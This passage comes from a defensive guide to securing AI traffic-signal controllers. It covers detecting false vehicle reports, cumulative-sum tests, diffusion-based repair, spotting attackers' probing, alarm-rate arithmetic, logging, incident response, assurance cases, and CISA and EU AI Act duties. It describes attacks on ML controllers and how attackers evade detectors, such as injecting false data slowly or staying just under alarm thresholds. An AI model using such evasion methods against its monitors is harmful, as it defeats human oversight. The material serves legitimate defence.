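| 75% | False queue | 100% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | False queue | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | False queue | 95.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 69.6% |

These are good results for a detector that uses equipment many junctions already have, but a false-alarm rate of 7 percent is high for everyday use. The simulated signal made between 70 and 140 plans in 4,000 seconds, or roughly 100 an hour, so the operator would get about seven false alarms an hour at each junction. If an attacker were active for one hour in every thousand, the operator would get about 95 true alarms for every 7,000 false ones.

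Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.07³, or 0.034 percent, about one every 29 hours. The detector would still catch 87 percent of attacks within their first three plans when a quarter of vehicles have radios. But real errors are not independent. Shen and colleagues traced most of the difficulty at low radio use to honest drivers who stop in an empty lane while waiting to cut into the queue beside it, and one such driver could set off several alarms in a row.

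I-SIG inferred a nonexistent queue from these drivers' reports, as it did from an attacker's. Ignoring such a report therefore improves the signal plan even when the driver is honest, but revoking an honest driver's certificate would be unfair. An operator should therefore ignore a report after one alarm but require much stronger evidence before acting against its sender.

The detector can run while the signal is operating. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the calculations took about 15 seconds, which left six seconds to watch for cars without radios before the next plan. This shorter watching time raised the false-alarm rate by at most 5 percentage points. Camera errors three times the normal size made little difference, because a harmful false position was usually more than 18 metres from the car's predicted position.

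The attackers in these tests did not try to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about it could report positions closer to the expected ones, and the study doesn't measure how much delay such an attacker could still cause. The third step needs adapting for a learned controller, which picks a phase without forecasting total delay. The vendor could run a short simulation with and without the suspicious vehicle, or check whether leaving the vehicle out changes the phase the controller picks.

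### False data that stays under every limit

An attacker can get around a limit on sudden changes by adding false vehicles slowly. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on a simulated signal that gave the green light to the movement with the longest average wait. The false cars had just arrived, so they lowered the average wait on their approach. The signal then served other traffic while real cars queued there.

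The team's first detector used a neural network to predict the number of vehicles on the approach, and raised an alarm if the reported number differed from the prediction by more than three. The attack began 400 seconds into the simulation, and the alarm came at about 1,750 seconds, more than 22 minutes later. The network predicted from recent data for the same approach, so as the false vehicles accumulated, its predictions came to include them.

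The second detector also used data from the previous intersection, which the attacker had not altered. It flagged the attack at several points when the number of false vehicles rose. The result supports comparing neighbouring intersections, but it comes from one simulated attack, and the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

An operator can also add up small differences instead of judging each one separately. In a cumulative-sum test, the software keeps a running total:

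new total = old total + vehicles reported − vehicles expected − allowance

Each minute, the software subtracts the expected count and a fixed allowance from the reported count, then adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. Suppose counts from the previous junction suggest that 10 vehicles a minute should arrive, and an attacker reports 12. A limit of three extra vehicles a minute would never catch this. With an allowance of one, the total rises by one each minute. If the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10, it does so in the eleventh minute, after 22 false vehicles.

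An attacker who adds only one vehicle a minute would still go undetected. The test therefore limits the long-run rate of false reports to roughly the allowance, and the operator can calculate the worst delay at that rate. A smaller allowance or a lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms when traffic varies naturally. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes the cumulative-sum test as designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible, and its simulations show the same trade-off when the threshold changes.

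Operators can set thresholds from past data instead of guessing. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, score how unusual each hour's readings are during a period without attacks. To allow false alarms in 1 percent of hours, an operator with 999 such hours would set the threshold at the 990th lowest score. The researchers also adjust the threshold as the seasons change. If the data from the initial period already contained false readings, the software would treat them as normal, so the operator should check that data against manual counts.

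Their study is about pedestrian counters in Melbourne, but it gives the best measure here of what comparing neighbouring sensors can achieve. People who enter a street junction have to leave it, apart from those who use a nearby door or station. The team added this rule to a detector and simulated an attacker who knew everything about the system. With one compromised counter, the rule reduced the largest error the attacker could cause without an alarm by 54 percent. With a third of the counters compromised, the reduction was only 19 percent, presumably because the attacker could make more of the false readings agree.

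Melbourne has counters on only 1.18 percent of its walkable street segments. A road with detectors at every signal provides far more data to compare, so the method may work better there, though nobody appears to have tested it. It would need to count or allow for traffic entering and leaving at car parks and side streets.

### Replace bad readings before the controller uses them

When a check fails, the software has to give the controller a different input. If it can trace the failure to one vehicle's report, it can drop that report. Otherwise, it can cap the count at what the lane can carry or use the loop count.

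The controller should not discard every report from an approach just because some are absurd. Otherwise, an attacker could report 20 cars in 10 seconds on somebody else's road and make the controller ignore the real cars there.

MDRC, the recovery system by Li and colleagues, estimates the correct readings with a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise. The developers add random noise to records of real traffic conditions and train the network to predict that noise. In use, MDRC starts from the corrupted readings and removes the estimated noise in steps, guided by the last few traffic states and the previous signal phase. If some sensors have failed, it keeps the good readings and fills in the rest.

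Li and colleagues trained the model on several cities so that it could adapt to a new one with as few as 50 to 100 samples. They compared MDRC with RobustLight, an earlier defence that also uses diffusion, on seven simulated datasets based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. MDRC's average travel time was 6.77 percent lower under attack and 12.75 percent lower when sensors failed. The gain over no defence can be much larger. In one Jinan test, under an attack designed to change the controller's decisions, the average trip took 455 seconds with no defence, 301 with RobustLight and 282 with MDRC.

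MDRC does not always help. In another Jinan test, with a rule-based controller and strong random noise, it lengthened the average trip from 307 to 321 seconds. The simulated attacks also spread noise across the readings, but a false queue on one approach can look like ordinary traffic and leave the model little noise to remove.

For a false queue, the tests with missing sensors are more relevant. If a check has identified which approach has false reports, the software can treat that approach's readings as missing and have MDRC estimate them from the other three approaches. Li and colleagues tested the loss of one approach's sensors with three controllers on five datasets. In all 15 combinations, trips were shorter with MDRC than with a fixed timing plan. With two approaches missing, the fixed plan was better in six of the 15, and in the worst case the average trip took 912 seconds with MDRC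 and 369 with the fixed plan. An operator could use MDRC when one approach is unreliable and consider falling back to the fixed plan when two are.

MDRC assumes that a separate detector has already flagged the bad readings. In the main experiments, the researchers applied MDRC directly to the corrupted data. They also ran a smaller test in Jinan with half the sensor readings missing, where the average trip took 704 seconds without repair. Repair cut this to 386 seconds when a detector found 80 percent of the missing readings, and to 485 seconds when it found 60 percent. A fixed plan took 428 seconds on the same dataset, so falling back to it would have been better than using repair with the weaker detector.

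The detector in that test never raised a false alarm. With a real detector like the one Shen and colleagues built, false alarms would sometimes cause MDRC to replace good readings with estimates, and the effect of those mistakes is unknown. A vendor that offers both the detector and MDRC should test them together, both with and without an attack.

Li and colleagues also tried the system with real equipment. They took an hour of measurements from 12 roadside detector channels, hid half of them, and found that filling the gaps with MDRC's estimates came closer to the truth than leaving them unfilled, which is a low standard. They then connected radars at a real intersection to a computer, a server and a commercial signal controller. This setup ran for 9.16 hours, or 32,389 cycles of about one second each. It produced a decision in all but 69 cycles (99.79 percent) and never recommended anything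 outside the permitted signal plan.

The long run tested whether the parts worked together. Nobody attacked the system during it, so it doesn't show how well MDRC would protect a junction from someone sending false reports. The run's log covers the path from the sensors to the signal controller, and the researchers timed MDRC separately. The repair takes about 28 milliseconds and the rest of the path about 10, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

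### Real cars and real button presses

No input check can catch a person who uses real traffic strategically. If ten drivers agree to queue in a lane, the loop, the camera and the radio reports will all correctly show ten cars. A driver who waits at the head of a lane to push up the lane's waiting time also produces accurate data. Rejecting that data would mean ignoring other drivers who are stuck there for ordinary reasons.

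Checks make large attacks harder. Without them, one person with a transmitter might fake 20 cars at each of many junctions, but with good checks they would need 20 real drivers at each one. The operator still has to limit what those drivers can do and look for patterns across many trials to notice them.

Crossing buttons get less protection, since one person is enough to trigger a request. Some crossings have a sensor at the kerb that cancels the request if the pedestrian walks away. But someone who presses the button and stays will still get a green signal every time, even if they don't mean to cross.

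## Watch for probing and respond to it

If people exploit a signal by queuing real cars or pressing a real button, an operator can detect it only by watching the junction over time. Signs include a change in who waits and who gets the green light, or a series of unusual tests beforehand.

### Measure each approach separately

A citywide average hides almost any exploit. Suppose a city has 500 junctions with equal traffic, and someone fakes ten vehicles per lane at one of them, as in the Cologne simulation. The average wait at that junction rises from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds, but the citywide average rises by only 0.02 seconds (10.1 ÷ 500), which nobody would notice.

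The junction's own average does show the attack, but not which road gains from it. For that, the operator has to split the figures by approach, as Saleh and colleagues did:

| Measure | No attack | 10 invented vehicles per lane | 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the attacker's approach | 2.2 seconds | 1.7 seconds | Not given |
| Wait on the other approaches | 3.2 seconds | 14.8 seconds | Not given |
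| Green share of the attacker's approach | 46% | 66% | 72% |
| Decisions that change the phase | 82% | 54% | 42% |
| Time spent on yellow | 25% | 16% | 13% |

The controller changed phase less often under attack, so the delay came from holding one road's green too long. An operator watching only for erratic lights would have missed the attack.

A high green share doesn't prove an attack, because a real queue has the same effect. Counting the cars that cross during the green helps to tell the two apart. Suppose 400 cars an hour use the approach. At a 46 percent green share, one car crosses for every 4.1 seconds of green. If the share rises to 66 percent and the number of cars stays the same, one crosses for every 5.9 seconds. If traffic had really grown, more cars would have crossed. This comparison can reveal invented cars, but not an attack by drivers who really queue there. The best sign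 of such an attack is a longer wait on the other roads.

The operator should calculate these figures from loop detectors or cameras, because vehicle reports may be false. Saleh and colleagues measured every waiting time from the true traffic data in their simulator, which isn't possible on a real street.

Many signals already record enough data to help reveal probing. Modern US controllers can log light changes and detector events up to ten times a second, according to the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026). Free software from Utah's transportation department uses these logs to report the longest wait for each movement in each cycle, and the greens that were too short to clear the queue. It also sends "watchdog alerts" about suspicious patterns. The National Academies give the example of a phase that keeps running to its maximum green at times when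 the road is normally quiet. Engineers usually blame a faulty detector, but a person who keeps an input switched on would produce the same pattern.

Coverage is uneven. In the National Academies' survey, 83 percent of state transportation departments used some form of these measures. Only 18 percent of the departments using the kind based on controller logs reported deploying it at full scale. According to an undated US government fact sheet, *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures (ATSPMs)*, public complaints are the main measure of performance for the vast majority of the country's more than 330,000 signals.

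There is also no standard way to combine the measures across a network. The National Academies describe a research scorecard that gives a corridor its lowest category score as its overall score. The same method would suit a security report, which could rank junctions by their worst approach.

The definition of normal traffic has to change with the day. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025), a study of freeway control, runs a separate detector for each known traffic pattern and uses the smallest mismatch among them, so an ordinary change of pattern causes no alarm. A city could do the same for school days, holidays and football matches, but it should tie each pattern to the calendar. Otherwise, an attacker could imitate match-day traffic on a quiet Tuesday without raising an alarm.

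### Detect the search itself

Online services can try to catch an attacker during the search, before it succeeds. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a detector for a picture classifier:

1. The software stores a compressed version of each account's recent pictures.
2. It measures how closely each new picture resembles the most similar ones in the store.
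3. If the resemblance is too close, it flags the account, because an attacker typically sends many slight variations of one picture.
4. The service bans the user, either immediately or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which one triggered the ban.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. Each ban forces the attacker to open another account, which is partly why flagged trials cost more than unflagged ones. Other researchers have since found ways to evade such detectors.

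*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that an online defender can't tell that two accounts belong to one person. The problem is worse at a junction, where people have no accounts and every passer-by is in effect a new user.

Similarity between inputs is also a poor sign of probing at a traffic signal, because commuters produce nearly the same inputs every morning. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe a similar problem with stills from a fixed security camera, which are so alike that they can look like an attack. To address this, they check whether the classifier's answers are related over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, whereas answers to ordinary frames should be independent. With this check, the detector flagged at most 6 percent of harmless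 sequences. The check wouldn't transfer easily to a traffic signal, because the lights affect the next queue, so even ordinary traffic always depends on the controller's last decision.

If an attacker trains a surrogate model and searches it for exploits offline, the preparation leaves no trace, and the operator's first chance to notice may be the first false report.

### What can stand in for an account

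The best substitutes are place and time. Software can count odd events on each approach to a junction in each 15-minute period. Examples are a crossing stage that nobody uses, a green with no cars or a reported vehicle that never reaches the loop. Someone who uses a crossing button to run the 126-trial comparison from the earlier estimate would leave 63 unused crossing stages at one corner in about three hours, which should stand out at most junctions.

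Two hundred commuters who each try a trick once would not stand out in this way. The operator would notice them only if one of the tricks worked and enough people used it to change wait times.

Complaints can reveal an exploit early, because the people it delays have a reason to call. Staff should record the approach, the direction of travel and the time, since a complaint that "the lights on Main Street are broken" is hard to match with a log. Three complaints about the same red light in a week are enough reason to investigate, even if no alarm has gone off. Someone should also search for videos about the city's signals about once a week. The TikTok demonstration of the traffic cone trick was public, so any robotaxi company could have found it.

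Cameras that read number plates, or receivers that record vehicles' radio identities, could link trials by the same person on different days, but they would also record everyone else. If 20,000 vehicles a day pass each of 500 junctions, the system would store 10 million sightings a day to look for one prober. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that an online service creates privacy risks if it stores users' queries for longer than it needs to. Those users chose to open an account, whereas drivers would be recorded without signing up.

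The operator can avoid most of this by counting events instead of people. It can save a short video clip around each alarm and delete the clip after a few days unless someone opens a case. For inputs that already identify the sender, such as app reports, the app company can look for repeated trials by account and send the operator only the result.

### How many alarms a city should expect

Suppose software checks each of 500 intersections every 15 minutes:

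500 × 96 = 48,000 checks a day

If the software checks for probing 48,000 times a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it raises 48 false alarms a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month. If the city has one real case a month and the software catches it, one alarm in 1,441 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes eight hours every day. Staff would probably stop checking carefully long before the real one arrived.

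Checking four approaches separately would quadruple false alarms to 192 a day. Waiting for two alarms in a row would remove only some false alarms, because a broken detector or a parked lorry can keep causing them for more than 15 minutes. If a second false alarm followed one in five of the original 48, about ten pairs a day would remain.

Counting each junction's alarms over a longer period may work better, since an exploit is repeatable by definition. At 48 false alarms a day across the city, each junction gets about 2.9 a month on average. If they fell at random, some junction in the city would reach ten in a month only about once every two and a half months. A commuter who used a trick every working day, and set off an alarm each time, would reach ten in two weeks. Many of the junctions that reach ten will have faulty detectors, which the city should fix anyway. A single severe event,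 such as a red light that exceeds the calculated maximum or an ambulance that gets stuck, still needs an immediate alarm.

Existing detectors for traffic signals are far from a 0.1 percent error rate. In *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows*, Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues (2025) simulated hackers who turned the lights at the busiest junction in Daytona Beach, Florida, all green or all red at random, and tried to detect the attack from traffic statistics alone. The abstract gives the best accuracy as 85 percent, but the results show at most 81.5 percent. The most useful signs were the longest time a vehicle stood still and the length of the jam. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. But if even 15 percent of ordinary checks raised an alarm, the city above would get 7,200 false alarms a day. This attack was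 also much cruder than adding a few extra vehicles to one road, which would probably be harder to detect.

Combining weak signs of an attack can reduce both false alarms and successful attacks. In *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, Ghanem (2026) compared defences for a simulated factory with 74 devices. Rules that reacted whenever one sign crossed a threshold produced 22 false alarms a day, and attackers still reached their goal in 7.1 percent of runs. A system that weighed the signs together produced 11 false alarms a day and cut the attackers' success to 3.3 percent. Ghanem designed the second system and tested it only in simulation, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real equipment. A junction's operator could apply the same idea by sending someone to inspect it only when several signs coincide, such as one road getting a high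 share of green time, few cars crossing during that time and traffic on the other roads waiting longer.

A buyer can compare products using the method of Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues. They set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, 1.1 percent, then measured the median number of hours it took to catch an attack and the share of attacks it hadn't caught after a week. If a vendor quotes only a detection rate, its detector could have achieved that rate by raising alarms constantly.

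### What to log

An investigator needs to be able to reconstruct each decision. The log should contain:

- every value the AI controller read, before and after any check or repair
- the source of each value, including the account or certificate if there is one
- the phase the AI controller chose, the software version, and any random numbers it used
- any limit or shield that changed the choice, and the lights that actually came on
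- counts from a loop or camera that the AI controller doesn't use, if the junction has one
- each alarm, who dealt with it and what they did

Logging takes little storage. A day of signal and detector events from one fully equipped intersection took about 19 megabytes in 2018, according to the National Academies, and newer compression could cut that by up to 90 percent. The Cologne controller's inputs would add only about half a megabyte a day, at 16 four-byte numbers for each of 8,640 decisions. The buyer should check that the product records these inputs, since a standard signal log may contain detector events but not the queue estimates that the AI controller made from them.

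The log should also be hard to alter. Sending a copy from the cabinet to another location every few minutes preserves the records even if someone later breaks into the equipment. The operator should keep the records long enough to cover a slow search for exploits, perhaps a year, but delete identities much sooner.

### Respond to a suspected exploit

1. **Confirm it with an independent sensor.** If the controller relies on vehicle reports, someone should look at the camera or the loop counts. If the queue is real, staff should find out whether a crash, a closed road or a school event explains it.
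2. **Fall back at that site.** The mildest effective step is to stop using the suspect input. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) suggests blocking crowdsourced data from untrusted sources, or going back to historical averages and trusted physical sensors. If that isn't enough, the junction can switch to actuated control or a fixed plan.
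3. **Replay the log in simulation.** Engineers feed the recorded inputs to the same version of the controller and check that it makes the same choices. They then simulate the junction with the suspect input removed. The difference in waits is an estimate of the harm.
4. **Search for variants.** The attackers that beat retrained versions of KataGo mostly used variations on a known trick. Testers should therefore start a trained attacker from the exploit they have found and let it change the timing, the approach and the number of vehicles.
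5. **Patch every site that shares the policy.** A temporary cap on the input can go to all of them on the same day. A retrained controller should go to a few junctions first, because it may handle honest traffic worse.
6. **Tell other operators.** The vendor knows who runs the same policy, so the contract should require it to warn all of them within a fixed time. The warning should give the input, the sign to look for in the logs and the temporary cap. It can leave out the exact sequence that triggers the exploit.

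An attacker can abuse the second step if any alarm puts a junction into a fixed plan for the rest of the day, because triggering the alarm would then be enough to slow traffic. An automatic fallback should therefore end after a set time, such as 30 minutes, unless an engineer extends it. Traffic must also run better under the fallback than under the attack, which was not the case with the fixed plan in Cologne. Dropping the false reports would probably have been the better response there if the junction had loops to supply the data instead.

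Staff should not have to invent these responses during an incident. Ghanem recommends a catalogue that states, for each action, the equipment it affects, its side effects, who must approve it, how long it may last and how to undo it. Entries should be as specific as "Ignore vehicle reports from the north at this junction for 30 minutes and use the loops", because two engineers could follow a vague instruction such as "Block suspicious data" in quite different ways.

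Some repairs will take years, such as fixing the Dutch priority system, which needs new equipment. Until the repair is finished, the operator will depend on the temporary cap and should test it as thoroughly as a permanent one.

### Let the public report exploits

A person who finds an exploit can use it, publish it, report it or forget it. The operator wants to make reporting the easiest of these. A phone number and junction code on the signal cabinet would let anyone on the pavement report odd behaviour. Researchers also need a written promise that the city won't sue them over good-faith tests that follow its stated rules. Legal threats like the one that followed Andrew Lemon's report on the Intelight controller discourage others from reporting what they find.

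A small reward for reporting a trick could exceed what most tricks are worth to the people who use them. A driver who saves 10 seconds on each of 250 working days saves about 42 minutes a year, worth $14 at $20 an hour, so a $100 reward equals about seven years of using the trick. That could persuade a commuter who would otherwise never have mentioned it. It wouldn't persuade a saboteur, and it might not persuade a delivery company with 200 vans, for which the same saving is worth about $2,800 a year.

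Rewards also invite people to experiment on live traffic. The rules should exclude stopping in a live lane, sending radio messages and imitating a bus or an ambulance. The city could pay people for describing something they noticed during an ordinary trip, and the operator would confirm it. The city could also give more ambitious testers a simulator with a copy of the controller. The simulator would help attackers too, so a cautious city might start by offering it only to invited researchers.

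### Whether secrecy helps

Keeping the controller's weights secret takes little effort and prevents some attacks. But it would have made almost no difference in Cologne, because the one-line rule did as much harm as an attack that used the weights and was subject to the same limits.

Secrecy can hurt the defender. The Michigan researchers could test I-SIG exhaustively because its code was open. If a vendor forbids outside testing, the buyer has to rely on the tests the vendor's own staff thought to run.

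The operator has more reason to hide alarm thresholds. Ghanem notes that attackers can learn from an alarm that always triggers at the same point. A patient attacker can then stay just below that point. The operator should share thresholds with auditors and independent testers but keep them out of public documents.

### Whether random decisions help

Random choices make a trick harder to confirm, as the earlier estimate for random timings showed, but a prober can compensate by repeating each trial. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), random answers misled a simple simulated attacker. A smarter one submitted each probe several times and discarded any probe that got inconsistent answers, which made its attacks more successful.

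Randomness can also give a persistent attacker an extra chance. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Suppose a randomised controller falls for a certain trick 10 percent of the time. The chance that the trick works at least once in N tries is:

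1 − 0.9^N

After 22 tries, the chance that the trick has worked at least once is 90 percent. If the trick fails once against a controller without randomness, it will fail every time in the same situation.

Lucas and colleagues studied image classifiers, where an attacker may need only one success. A commuter who wants a quicker trip every day cares about the average time saved, so a trick that works one time in ten is worth only a tenth as much as one that always works. The Nag Factor matters more at a traffic signal when a single success does serious harm, such as trapping an ambulance.

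The researchers also removed the randomness from three published defences and found that it had contributed little to their strength. One defence lost some strength when it used a single fixed noise pattern, but recovered fully when it alternated among three patterns. Fixed behaviour is also easier to test. With a randomised controller, the operator needs more simulated runs to find the same exploit, and can't replay an incident exactly unless the log includes the random numbers.

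Randomising the monitoring makes more sense than randomising the lights. The cumulative-sum test described earlier, for example, could use a random threshold between 8 and 12 each day instead of always using 10. An attacker who learned on Monday that a sum of 9 did not set off the alarm might set it off with the same sum on Tuesday, and other road users' waits would not change.

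## Make the assurance case and meet the rules

After testing a controller, limiting what it can do, checking its inputs and setting up monitoring, an operator still has to decide whether to switch the controller on. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them. It starts with a claim about the junction, divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or disprove, and records the doubts that remain.

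### Write a claim and try to break it

For the four-phase junction whose time limits cap every red at 144 seconds, the top claim could be "No public input can hold any approach at red for longer than 144 seconds." Unlike "The system is secure", this claim has a definite test, because a single red of 150 seconds would disprove it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't skip a phase or change the order | Engineers request phases out of order on a test bench, and the cabinet refuses | Someone may change the cabinet's settings later |
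| No green lasts more than 40 seconds, and no clearance more than 6 | Engineers request longer ones, and the cabinet refuses | An external command may switch off the maximum green |
| Every public input acts within these limits | The inventory traces each input to the point where it takes effect | Emergency requests may bypass the limits |
| The fallback respects the same limit | Its normal red is 99 seconds | A red may last longer during the handover |
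| The operator would notice a longer red | An alarm goes off when engineers force one on the bench | The alarm may fail on the street |

The claim doesn't hold as written because of the doubt about emergency requests. If a false request holds one road's green for an extra minute, the other roads wait up to 204 seconds. The city could exclude emergency requests from the claim and write a separate one for them. A strict cap on emergency requests might delay a real fire engine, so the city may have to accept some risk. A named official should sign off on that risk.

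The handover also makes the claim false. Suppose an approach has been red for almost 144 seconds when an alarm switches the junction to its fixed plan, and the plan starts with the phase after the one that was about to turn green. The approach then waits for three more phases of 31 seconds each, for a total of almost 237 seconds. Anyone who can set off the alarm with false reports can cause this. A simple fix is to start the plan with whichever phase is due next, but a team that tested the AI and the fallback separately could easily miss the problem.

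Drivers can still face long delays even if the claim about red lights is true, because the tenth car in a queue may need several greens to get through. The city therefore needs a second claim, such as "No false report that one person can send raises the average wait by more than four seconds." The city needs tests to support this claim because the time limits can't establish it.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

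Suppose a vendor runs 3,000 random trials and finds no exploit. By the 3/N rule, the vendor can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a trial revealing an exploit is at most about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent.

A rate of 0.1 percent sounds reassuring until the public starts making trials. At 200 trials a day, it would allow one success every five days. Stronger claims need many more clean trials:

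| What the city wants to claim, with 95% confidence | Clean random trials needed |
|---|---|
| At most one success every five days at one junction | 3,000 |
| At most one a year at one junction | 219,000 |
| At most one a year across 500 junctions that share a policy | About 110 million |

If each trial lasts 90 seconds, 219,000 trials take 228 days of simulated traffic, which is practical on several computers. The 110 million trials would take about 312 years.

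The bound covers only trials chosen the way the vendor chose them, so it doesn't apply to people who choose their next trial by what worked before. Running more trials doesn't solve this larger problem. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 tricks works, and it works every time. A vendor that picks 3,000 tricks at random, with repeats allowed, has a 74 percent chance of missing it. Somebody who finds the trick will reuse it and succeed 100 percent of the time, not 0.1 percent.

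Tests with trained attackers give better evidence, but the sample size is the number of attackers, however many trials each one made. If ten separately trained attackers all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26 percent. Getting that bound below 5 percent takes 59 failed attackers. The bound holds only if the next attacker is trained in the same way, so the assurance case should describe the training as well as give the percentage.

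### What the joint guidance asks of operators

The guidance that CISA, Australia's ACSC and partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, and names the automation of vehicle traffic as an example. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Operators should know its particular risks, agree who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its output against other sensors.
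2. Consider whether to use it. Operators should first ask whether an established technology would meet the need, then look at data security, suppliers and how the AI fits with older equipment.
3. Set up governance and assurance. This includes audits, clear roles and thorough testing.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The guidance recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include the actual hardware, and only then on the live system. For a traffic signal, the second stage could be a spare cabinet, with its conflict monitor, connected to a traffic simulator. The guidance sets no pass mark or number of trials, so the operator has to choose both.

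To oversee AI components, operators should list each one and everything that relies on it, log its inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour. They should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. In the earlier example, this calculation showed that one alarm in 1,441 was real.

CISA and its partners also want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Nobody can approve 360 phase choices an hour, but the guidance allows a person to step in at set points instead, based on safety thresholds and readings from other sensors. An engineer could approve the limits in advance and get a call when a red light approaches its maximum length. An auditor might not accept that as human oversight, so the city should ask before relying on it.

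Failsafes should let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should add the new ways the AI can fail, such as the 237-second handover, to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

Most of the guidance concerns compromised networks, data and suppliers. It mentions "adversarial inputs" once, as an example of an attack type for operators to add to their threat models. It doesn't discuss a person who misleads a controller by pressing a button or stopping a car. The announcement from NSA (2025) lists six key mitigations, none of them specifically for manipulation through ordinary inputs. One is to push data out to a separate AI system where appropriate. This can deny an intruder a route into the control network, but the AI system would still receive data showing a false queue. A city could follow most of this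 advice and still have no evidence about probing.

### When EU law treats a signal controller as high-risk

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act classes them as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary life (*Recital 55*).

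Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must cope with errors and faults, for instance through backups or failsafe plans, and resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must also be protected against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A false radio report fits the description of such an input well. Someone who actually presses a crossing button is harder to classify, because everyone is authorised to press it.

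A vendor may be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this works only to the extent that the vendor's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the same requirements. A buyer should check whether the declaration covers misleading inputs or only matters such as access and updates.

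The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems for public authorities, which run most traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city that installs a high-risk controller in November 2027 would therefore have almost three years to comply, but a controller installed a month later would have to comply from the start.

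#### Whether cutting congestion counts as safety

Whether a traffic signal controller counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails, as well as on what the vendor says it is for. Under the new Article 6(1a) in the regulation of July 2026, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience isn't a safety component. A vendor could cite this as some support for arguing that its controller only shortens queues and that the conflict monitor handles safety. But Article 6(1b) overrides Article 6(1a) if the system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

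The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples from draft guidelines, classifies an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. It does the same for a controller that exchanges data with road users and gives some of them priority, much like the Dutch signals that took reports from cycling apps. The Commission's reasons include gridlock, blocked ambulances and a greater risk of accidents. A system that analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes is not high-risk.

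The electricity and gas examples favour the vendor more. A tool that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk either if the pipelines' existing safety systems work independently. A signal vendor could make the same argument about its conflict monitor, but the monitor doesn't prevent a ten-minute queue that holds up an ambulance.

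A controller that changes live lights is therefore probably high-risk, unless the city can show that its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. Strict limits outside the AI would help show this. The classification isn't settled. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The draft also predates the regulation's new wording, so a buyer should look for a final version.

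Adding a human approver to such a controller would not change its risk class. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft, because it doesn't alter the system's purpose. Google's Green Light may still fall outside the high-risk category, since it proposes new timings and doesn't change the lights itself.

A further condition could exclude many small cities. As McCann FitzGerald summarises the draft, a system is high-risk under this heading only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could be high-risk in a capital and not in the next town, although the same trick would work in both. Any organisation, including a small city without that status, can require high-risk compliance in its tender documents, and it doesn't have to tell the vendor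 whether it has the status.

The European Commission counts AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdowns. It excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision because it considers the link to harm indirect, though it accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability. An operator whose customers can influence those forecasts should still test them for manipulation.

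### The United States, the United Kingdom and the standards

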